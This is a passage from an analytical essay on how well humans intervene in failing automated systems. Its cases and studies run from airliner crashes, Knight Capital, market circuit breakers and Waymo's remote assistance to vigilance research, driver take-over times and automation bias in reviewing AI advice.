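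Soon after the crash, Roger Cox, a retired American investigator, asked in Fortune (2018) why one crew had coped and the next had not. KNKT's findings partly explain the difference. An engineer had told the first captain about the sensor replacement, the captain had discussed it with his crew, and a third pilot was watching. The second crew's cockpit recording contains no discussion of the aircraft's earlier problems. They would have learned little from the log anyway, because the first captain had recorded the disagreements between instruments but not the shaking column, the runaway stabiliser or the use of the cutout switches. The switches were also back in their normal position after landing, so mechanics in Jakarta worked on the wrong parts. The first captain also filed an incomplete report online, outside office hours, and the airline's safety department had not processed it when the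 aircraft took off again.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew knew more about MCAS than the first crew had, because Boeing had issued a bulletin after the first crash. They discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them soon after the second activation, but before they had corrected enough of the stabiliser's downward tilt. They had to keep pulling hard, and the first officer reported that the manual trim wheel was not working. According to the NTSB, brief electric inputs about 32 seconds before impact suggest that the crew had turned the stabiliser motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

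The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. In a letter to the FAA (NTSB, 2019), it said the official guidance on pilots' responses was inadequate. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, partly blamed the number of simultaneous alarms for the difference between the crews' responses and Boeing's assumptions.

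### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Unlike the pilots, who had to keep flying while they worked out what was wrong, staff at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, could have disconnected their faulty system and then looked for the cause. On 1 August 2012 the system kept trading for about 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

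Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing the result. The new code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. When orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept buying and selling after the orders were complete. The router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

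Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff noticed unusually large holdings in an account for unmatched trades. However, their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit, raised no automatic alarm and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy.

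The technicians searched for the cause while the router was still connected. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This was reasonable, since the new code was the obvious recent change. But Power Peg then handled the orders on those servers too, and the fault spread from one server to all eight.

The loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute. If it had built up evenly, disconnecting the router after ten minutes would have saved over $350 million, though the real rate must have varied, especially after the failed fix. The SEC found that Knight had no guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system. The technicians also had some reason to hesitate, because Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting the router would have stopped legitimate orders too.

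Even a quick human response would have been slow compared with the trading. Knight built up unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting shares bought and shares sold short, at an average of about $2.5 million a second. The account for unmatched trades had a limit of $2 million, which the router could have passed in about a second. Only an automatic control could have enforced that limit, and Knight had not connected it to one. The firm had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

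### What investigations leave out

The table compares the times in these cases. Some are approximate, and nobody can measure the available time for a crew that recovered.

| Case | Available time | Response time | Link that failed or held | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | A little under 2 hours before the core began to uncover | 2 hours 22 minutes to close the backup valve | Understanding failed | About half the core melted, and the containment held |
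| Chernobyl | Seconds | About 18 seconds for full insertion of the rods | The action failed and may have made the surge worse | The reactor exploded |
| Petrov | At most about 30 minutes | About 5 minutes, by his account | Understanding held, on uncertain evidence | The false alarm went no further |
| Lion Air, 28 October | Unknown | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Understanding held, with a third pilot's help | Safe landing |
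| Lion Air, 29 October | About 9 minutes from the first activation | Under 2 seconds to pull the column, but the crew never used the cutout | Understanding failed | 189 deaths |
| Ethiopian Airlines | Under 4 minutes from the first activation | Under a minute to reach the cutout | The action failed, because the stabiliser was still out of position | 157 deaths |
| Knight Capital | 89 minutes of e-mails before the opening, then losses from the start | About 45 minutes | Noticing and understanding failed, and staff had no rule for disconnecting | Loss of over $460 million |

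These cases show how interventions fail, but not how often. To estimate a probability of failure on demand, investigators would have to divide the number of failures by the number of occasions when someone needed to intervene, but they usually learn about an occasion because it ended badly. The same ten crash reports could reflect a failure rate of 1% if crews had faced the fault 1,000 times, or 50% if they had faced it 20 times.

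The first Lion Air flight shows how a successful rescue can go unnoticed. Under Indonesian rules, it was a serious incident that required an official investigation. But the captain's report made it look like a routine technical problem, and we know the details mainly because the aircraft crashed the next day. Boeing's records list 27 stall warnings during or soon after take-off on 737s between 2001 and 2018. In 26 of these cases, the crew turned back, diverted or flew on to their destination. Few people outside the industry have heard of any of these flights. Petrov's case, which became famous because he was right, has the opposite bias.

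Hindsight makes the surviving evidence harder to judge. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events. Those who had read how an event turned out rated that outcome as more likely than those who had not, even when he asked them to ignore it. Knight's 97 e-mails now look like a clear warning, but the SEC does not say how many other automatic messages the staff received that morning. If the missiles in 1983 had been real, Petrov's decision would look like a terrible mistake, even though he would have had the same reasons for it.

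Investigators can reduce this problem by checking how other people behave in the same situation. The similar mistakes at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island are better evidence of a misleading gauge than anyone's later opinion of what the operators should have seen. KNKT also used a re-creation of the second Lion Air flight in Boeing's engineering simulator. Although the pilots in the simulator were in no danger, they said the controllers' instructions distracted them and added significantly to their workload.

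## How often intervention succeeds in ordinary operation

### Pilots and malfunctions

NASA researchers have looked for the successful interventions that accident reports leave out. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) note that human error plays a part in up to 80% of aviation accidents, a figure some people use to argue for replacing pilots with machines. But a working group of regulators and industry had estimated that crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights, and in most cases they do so smoothly.

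People often combine the two percentages into a single ratio, starting from about 629,000 safe flights for every accident. If 20% of those flights had a malfunction, crews handled about 126,000 malfunctions per accident. Dividing by the 80% of accidents that involve human error gives

629,000 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 157,000

successful interventions for each accident involving human error.

This comparison unfairly makes pilots look almost infallible. Every accident in the ratio did serious harm, whereas most of the malfunctions might not have led to an accident even if the crew had ignored them. Nobody knows how many of the malfunctions were dangerous, so the table uses several guesses. The calculations count every accident involving human error as a dangerous malfunction that the crew mishandled, which exaggerates the failure rate because many accidents begin in other ways.

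| Share of malfunctions that would cause an accident without the crew | Accidents prevented for each one involving human error | Crew's failure rate on dangerous malfunctions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 157,000 | 0.0006% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 157 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 | 6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 | 39% |

The same records could therefore come from crews who almost never fail or from crews who fail more than a third of the time when it matters.

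The ratio also leaves out many successes, because pilots deal with storms, traffic and unexpected autopilot behaviour as well as malfunctions. Holbrook and colleagues looked for these successes by interviewing pilots and tower controllers and searching flight data. On one flight, the crew reset the aircraft's target speed in time to avoid flying too fast at 1,000 feet. Pilots seldom report such corrections because they consider them part of the job. Researchers can find corrections in the flight data, but they have to ask the crew why they made them.

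Not every departure from a plan prevents harm, so the reason for it matters. In an earlier analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, only 12.4% kept fully to the height and path limits of the published arrival routes. Some of the other crews may have been avoiding a storm or may have flown imprecisely. Holbrook and colleagues do not claim to know how many departures had each cause.

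### Counting a person as a safeguard

Chemical engineers have to estimate a plant's failure rate before they build it. In *layer of protection analysis*, they estimate how often a dangerous fault will start and multiply this by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. They commonly assume that a trained operator has a failure probability of 0.1.

A plant can claim this figure only if it meets the conditions that Bridges (2017) sets out in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, drawing on guidelines from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. The operator's response must be independent of the other safeguards. If an operator's mistake started the fault, the plant cannot count on the same operator to correct it, because whatever caused the mistake, such as tiredness or poor instructions, is probably still there.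 An alarm that sounds through the plant's control system also does not normally count if the engineers have already counted that system as a safeguard.

The operator also needs enough time. Bridges, a safety consultant, applies the usual rule that the response may take at most half the available time. He wants to allow more than 5 minutes for a response from the control room and more than 10 if someone has to go out into the plant, so the fault must leave more than 10 or 20 minutes in total. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had less than four minutes after MCAS first activated, too little for a chemical plant following this rule to count an operator as a safeguard. Pilots rehearse emergencies far more than most plant operators do, but Boeing had counted on a response within three seconds.

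Finally, the operators have to practise, perhaps with one drill per person per year for each alarm. Confirming even a modest failure rate takes many drills. Operators who fail 10% of the time have about a 5% chance of getting through 29 drills without a failure (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), so a plant needs about 29 successes in a row to be reasonably sure that its operators fail less often than that. It needs about 299 to be equally sure that they fail less than 1% of the time. A plant with ten operators would take about three years to run 29 drills and thirty years to run 299. Bridges lets plants switch to expert judgement after the first year or two, which takes less work but provides much weaker evidence.

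Suppose a fault that raises the pressure in a tank occurs once in ten years. An operator who sees the alarm fails to stop it with a probability of 0.1, and a relief valve fails with a probability of 0.01. The expected frequency of an accident is

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or one accident in 10,000 years.

This multiplication is valid only if the operator and the valve fail independently. Suppose the pressure gauge and the relief valve share a pipe, and in 1% of faults the pipe is blocked. The operator then gets no alarm and the valve cannot release the pressure. In the other 99% of faults, both safeguards work as before, so the frequency is

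0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011 per year,

or one accident in about 910 years. The blockage is rare, but it makes accidents 11 times as frequent. A relief valve ten times as reliable would hardly help, because it would only lengthen the interval to about 990 years. Moving the gauge to a separate pipe would lengthen it to about 5,000 years, even if the valve's pipe still blocked as often.

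### Trading halts

Share prices can collapse in less time than Bridges allows an operator to close a valve. Many stock exchanges therefore use *circuit breakers*, automatic rules that stop trading after a large price move so that people have time to work out what is happening. Knight Capital had no comparable limit on its faulty router.

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A joint investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that a large fund had used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, without regard to price or time. The futures fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic rule at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and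 then rose.

Five seconds is too short for anyone to diagnose a market crash, so the pause more likely helped by giving buyers, many of them computer programs, time to place orders before the next sale. The price might also have recovered without it. Many individual shares kept falling because the pause did not cover them, and some sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, and for those trades the cancellations did more good than the pause.

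American regulators then tightened the rules for halting the whole stock market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The 7% limit halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread.

| Date | S&P 500 at the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2020 | About −7% | −7.6% |
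| 12 March 2020 | About −7% | −9.5% |
| 16 March 2020 | About −8% | −12.0% |
| 18 March 2020 | About −7% | −5.2% |

The trading halts in March 2020 took effect every time, and the market never reached the 13% limit. But on three of the four days, it closed below the level at which trading had been halted. A pause can interrupt a panic or a runaway program, but investors were also reacting to real bad news, which a 15-minute halt could not change. The falls might have been worse without the halts, but there is no way to test this.

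China's circuit breaker may have made the market's fall worse. From January 2016, a move of 5% in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended trading for the day. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the whole session lasted about half an hour, including the pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

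The Chinese regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors who expect a halt sell quickly while they still can, and their sales bring the halt closer. The two limits were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt investors knew the second was near. The effect is hard to separate from other causes, such as the fall in China's currency that week. But if the regulator was right, the investors acted differently because they expected a halt, as agents in the shutdown problem do when they expect to be shut down.

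### Remote help for robotaxis

Robotaxis are taxis with nobody at the wheel. When the software cannot determine how to proceed, it can send a question to a person in a distant office. *Advice, not control* (2026), by Waymo, the largest American operator, explains that remote staff answer specific questions rather than watching the cars continuously, and that the car's software can reject their answers. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

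Waymo's remote staff do not steer its cars, but according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some of them can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph. Waymo said they had never done so outside training. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph.

To judge how much this help contributes to safety, researchers would need to know how often the cars ask for it and how often the answer is right. In 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often their cars ask for help. All seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In 2023 the chief executive of Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, said that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. At that rate, 3,000 cars on the road at once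 would keep 60 to 120 people busy. Waymo's cars may need much less help, but no one can check this from the company's public figures.

Remote staff also make mistakes. All the companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the NTSB found that, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. One case does not give a failure rate, but it shows that the software does not always catch a remote worker's mistakes.

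#### When many cars ask at once

A remote worker who answers one car well can still fail when many cars need help at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 100 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits long. If 200 arrive, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request has 600 ahead of it and waits more than four minutes, even though each worker is as fast and accurate as before.

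On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. That day its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but many requests came at once, and some cars sat in the road waiting for an answer.

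The table combines Waymo's filing to California's transport regulator (2026) with text messages described in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark, and for several hours Waymo's cars have no notable difficulty |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
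| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive texts back that all the locations he reported are clear |

Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge in requests began and nearly six hours after the first traffic signal went dark. It had little warning in the early hours because the cars coped well until requests came in faster than staff could handle them.

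Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, by the company's count. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The figure of "over 1,500" stalled robotaxis in some reports, including one from SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency, seems to be a count of stops rather than cars. Waymo says some of the stops had ordinary causes such as traffic, so the figures do not show how often remote help came too late.

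The 96% success rate counts as a success any car that eventually moved off, however much trouble it caused first. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered the emergency services. They delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut.

Emergency services struggled to reach anyone who could move the cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Since July 2026, a California law has required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds. The hotline was a second way to intervene, but the same power cut had overloaded both it and the remote staff.

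A loss of mobile phone service may also have been a cause. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* says that service failed along with the power, which cut the cars off from the company. Waymo's account mentions only the surge in requests. Extra staff cannot help a car that has lost its connection, so the two explanations call for different remedies.

A robotaxi also has no fully safe way to wait for help. Stopping protects its passengers and whoever is directly in front of it, but a car that stops in a junction can endanger a patient several streets away by delaying an ambulance. The cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, staff may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

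#### More staff or fewer requests

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for disasters. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she argues that remote staff are there for when the system does not respond as it should. By contrast, Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, thinks Waymo's cars could have pulled over by themselves and that less human involvement would make them safer.

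Cummings's remedy is expensive because demand is so uneven. If an emergency produces ten times the usual number of requests, a company has to keep ten times the usual staff on call or accept a queue. Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. Its managers can now tell the whole fleet about a power cut, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to a Waymo director (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). It has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should help it respond sooner.

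This removes the queue for the problem Waymo has already seen, because one instruction to the fleet can replace thousands of separate answers. It also removes a check, and a mistaken instruction to the fleet could affect hundreds of junctions at once, whereas a remote worker who wrongly tells one car to proceed endangers only one. Whether the change makes the cars safer depends on how often the confirmations caught real mistakes, which Waymo has not published.

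The fix also does not help with jams that have other causes. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio park, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but some cars ran out of power and tow trucks had to remove them.

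## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Waymo's records show how many stopped cars started moving again, but not how often a remote worker should have intervened and didn't. Experimenters avoid this problem by introducing the faults themselves, so they can count how many the participants caught and how many they missed. However, the faults are artificial, the stakes are low, and the participants are very often students rather than professionals.

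### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British aircrew searched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay by watching a radar screen for small blips. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and responded whenever it made a double step.

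In Mackworth's two-hour sessions, detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Mackworth also found that an interruption, such as a telephone message, could restore performance. In many later experiments, the decline in detection was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

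Signal detection theory suggests that people often miss signals because they have become less willing to report them, rather than because they have stopped seeing them. The theory distinguishes between people's ability to tell a signal from its background and the amount of evidence they need before they report one. In many of the experiments, people could still tell signals from the background but needed more evidence before reporting one, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were.

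Ignoring a warning sign can be reasonable when faults are rare. Suppose a flicker on a display is 20 times as likely when a machine is faulty as when it is healthy. If one reading in ten comes from a faulty machine, the chance that the flicker means a fault is 20 ÷ (20 + 9), or 69%. If only one reading in 1,000 does, the chance is 20 ÷ (20 + 999), or about 2%. A supervisor who ignores the flicker on a very reliable machine will therefore nearly always be right, but will miss a fault when one occurs.

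Several things besides rarity make detection worse. People miss more signals when uneventful readings go by faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. They also miss more when they cannot predict where or when a signal will appear. Sounds are easier to monitor than visual displays, and signals that people can both see and hear are easier still.

Experiments conflict on whether people get worse over time at monitoring complicated displays. In one, people who had to watch three displays at once got worse from the first signal onward. In others, people watched 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. Training may explain some of the difference. When people had practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until it was automatic, their performance stayed steady.

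#### Whether the decline occurs at work

Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, questioned whether laboratories had discovered a natural limit on attention or created one. He suggested that attention declines because people are forced to monitor something. But many jobs supervising automation also force people to monitor, so attention could decline in those jobs too. The classic experiments may be a poor guide to driving. Cabrall et al. (2016) compared the experiments' tasks with those in published studies of drivers' vigilance and found little overlap.

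The largest test in real work comes from breast screening in England, where two experts read each woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray). In a trial at 46 centres covering nearly 1.2 million women, researchers had some second readers go through each batch of mammograms in the reverse order from the first reader. If attention faded during a batch, this would keep the same women from getting two tired readers. Reversing the order made no difference to how many cancers the readers found.

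Researchers then looked at how individual readers performed over time. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports no sign of the laboratory pattern. As the readers worked through a batch, they became faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they caught did not change significantly. Each reader examines at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, so they have far more practice than Mackworth's subjects had. They also have to decide on every image, whereas someone watching a machine may do nothing for hours. The result is therefore more encouraging about people who review cases one by one than about people who wait for an alarm.

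### Taking back control of a car

Drivers of partly automated cars face the second kind of task. The car drives itself until it meets something it cannot handle, and then the driver has to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. Nearly all the experiments used driving simulators. Take-over time ran from a warning, or from the appearance of a hazard if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

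Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control from the automated system. A car at 70 mph covers about 85 metres in that time. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study to estimate what changed the time. Some of these estimates are based on five or fewer studies.

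| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Looking at a screen with hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Warning by sound instead of by sight alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
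| More time available | 1.35 seconds longer |

Drivers who had more time to take over took longer because they checked their mirrors and settled into position first, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Age had no consistent effect, although older people generally react more slowly.

In the researchers' statistical model, each factor multiplies the expected take-over time. The time is 2.15 seconds when the warning includes sound, the hazard is urgent, and the driver is looking at a screen with both hands free. Holding the device multiplies this by 1.26, having to allow for other traffic by 1.20, and losing the sound by 1.24. Together, these raise the time to about 4 seconds. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a later review of 51 studies, also finds that warnings help, but it finds that heavier traffic goes with shorter times. The effect of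 traffic may depend on whether it mainly makes the situation more urgent or gives the driver more to check.

A safety margin also has to cover the slowest drivers, not just the average one, because the slowest are the ones who crash. Suppose that drivers' reaction times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.35 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, the lopsided curve common for reaction times. About 6% of drivers would need more than five seconds and about 1% more than seven. These percentages are only an illustration, and the true share of slow drivers could be higher. Some participants in the experiments never reacted at all, and the published averages exclude them. Earlier reviewers judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and about ten seconds adequate.

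#### Fast but wrong

These experiments measure the time until the driver touches the controls, whether or not the action helps. To respond well, a driver has to notice the warning, look at the road, work out what is wrong, choose between braking and steering, and move hands and feet into place, but drivers can act without working out what is wrong. In several studies, some drivers took over quickly and then braked or swerved dangerously, particularly when they had little time or were distracted by a demanding task.

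Zhang and colleagues warn that a short takeover time may be a sign of danger, since the shortest times occur in emergencies. The pilots of the second Lion Air flight also reacted quickly, pulling back on the column in under two seconds, but they never used the cutout switches that would have helped. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving drivers more time, through longer-range sensors or warnings sent between cars, rather than trying to make them react faster.

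### Believing the computer

In the driving experiments, the car usually alerts people when they have to act. Intervening is harder when the machine is wrong and gives no sign of it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automatic system's output, or the absence of a warning, without checking. It produces errors of omission, in which people miss a fault because the system did not report it, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice.

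The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment they published in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while responding to gauges that strayed into the red and to markers on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

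The students with the aid knew that it could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. In six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt when it should have, and in six it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid was silent | 41% | 3% |
| Wrong instructions followed | 65% | None given |
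| Correct responses across all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed every one. The aid still improved overall performance because it was right 88 times, so an employer who looked only at average accuracy would buy it. The first two rows matter more to someone relying on the operator to catch the aid's mistakes, and by that measure the students were poor protection.

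The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they still failed to check it in particular cases. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about such errors, because a computer aid can cause mistakes in several ways and training does not address all of them. For example, because the joystick needed constant attention, a student might have used the aid to decide when to look at the gauges, without having any view about how reliable it was.

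Professional pilots did little better in a related test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, but under the pressure of the moment virtually all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

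#### A second person, a reminder and a warning

Skitka then tested three remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some received the word "Verify" with every instruction. Some learned in training that they must check each instruction, and others learned about automation bias and how to avoid it.

Adding a second person had no measurable effect. On average, the students missed 31% of the events that the aid did not report. If two people had each missed 31% independently, a pair would have missed only about 10%. The second student had to do arithmetic problems while monitoring the display, so the experiment did not test two people giving the display their full attention. But real co-pilots also have other work, and people often put in less effort when they share a task.

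The reminder to verify did not help either, nor did telling students that they must check. Teaching them about automation bias cut the share of wrong instructions they followed to 43%, compared with 64% after ordinary training, but it did not help them catch faults that the aid missed. This may be because an instruction gives people something to check, whereas nothing prompts them to look when the aid misses a fault. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable supervisors to remain aware of automation bias. On this evidence, that awareness should help somewhat when a system gives bad advice, but very little when it fails to raise an alarm.

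### Checking the work of modern AI

A 2023 study of medical imaging closely resembles Skitka's test of wrong instructions. The radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

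Doctors using chatbots make similar mistakes. In a randomised trial described in a 2025 preprint by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the experimenters had put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the physicians who got sound advice. All 44 had taken a course on using AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped, but the course did not stop the errors from lowering scores. Because the cases were written, there was also no patient who might have said something that exposed an error.

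An explanation of an AI's reasoning might help a supervisor spot a flaw, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared explanations with designs that force people to think, such as making them wait for the AI's answer or decide before seeing it. Participants followed wrong advice less often with the forcing designs than with explanations alone. They also liked these designs less, which gives companies a commercial reason not to use them.

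Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, a reviewer who relies on personal judgement to correct answers will more often replace a right answer with a wrong one. That reviewer may still be useful for catching rare, severe errors, which an average over all cases does not measure.

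#### Approving code and agents' actions

A programmer reviewing AI-written code, or a user approving an AI agent's actions, faces the difficulties in these experiments all at once. Most requests are harmless, they may arrive quickly, and each comes with an implied recommendation to approve it. The vigilance research suggests that people will be poor at detecting the harmful ones in those conditions, although a programmer can run tests on the code, while Mackworth's subjects had no way to test the dial.

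Approval rates alone cannot show how good this supervision is. If one request in 500 is harmful, a user who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%, and one who rejects only the harmful requests has a rate of 99.8%. To tell them apart, a company would have to plant requests that look harmful but cannot do real damage, and count how many each user approves. Planted requests might also train users. In several vigilance experiments cited by the National Academies, people who had practised with frequent signals later detected more of them, even after signals became rare.

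Herrmann proposes another way for supervisors to learn how far to trust a system. An engineer who receives an AI warning that a pump is about to fail can get a spare ready, ignore the warning and see whether the pump fails. She can also look up old failures and check whether a less sensitive setting would still have predicted them. Ignoring the warning works for a pump because a mistake does little harm and she soon learns the result, but it would be a bad way to test a warning about a reactor.

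### Rules that require a human overseer

Many governments respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can do the job. Since the evidence suggests that they often can't, he thinks the policies do harm as well as failing to help, because an overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable and gives the agency and the vendor someone to blame when it goes wrong. The safety driver in the Uber case was blamed in roughly this way.

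Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification before the agency could adopt the system.

The best reply is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which designers can change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that effective overseers need enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Skitka's students had the power and the facts but too little spare attention, so giving them fewer duties might have helped more than another reminder. This reply is compatible with most of Green's proposal, since an agency could use these requirements to decide what evidence to produce.

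A more direct objection is that a weak check may be better than none. Skitka's students followed 65% of the wrong instructions, so they stopped 35%. If an agency's system makes 1,000 wrong decisions a year and an overseer stops 35% of them, 650 people suffer instead of 1,000. But 1,300 people suffer if having an overseer persuades the agency to adopt a worse system, or to use the same one more widely, and the number of wrong decisions rises to 2,000. At this rate of detection, the rule does net harm if it raises the number of wrong decisions by more than about 54%.

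The disagreement therefore depends on how many errors overseers catch and how many bad systems an agency would have rejected if it could not have promised human oversight. Experiments can measure the first number but cannot easily measure the second, on which Green's argument depends heavily.

### Stakes, shifts and teams

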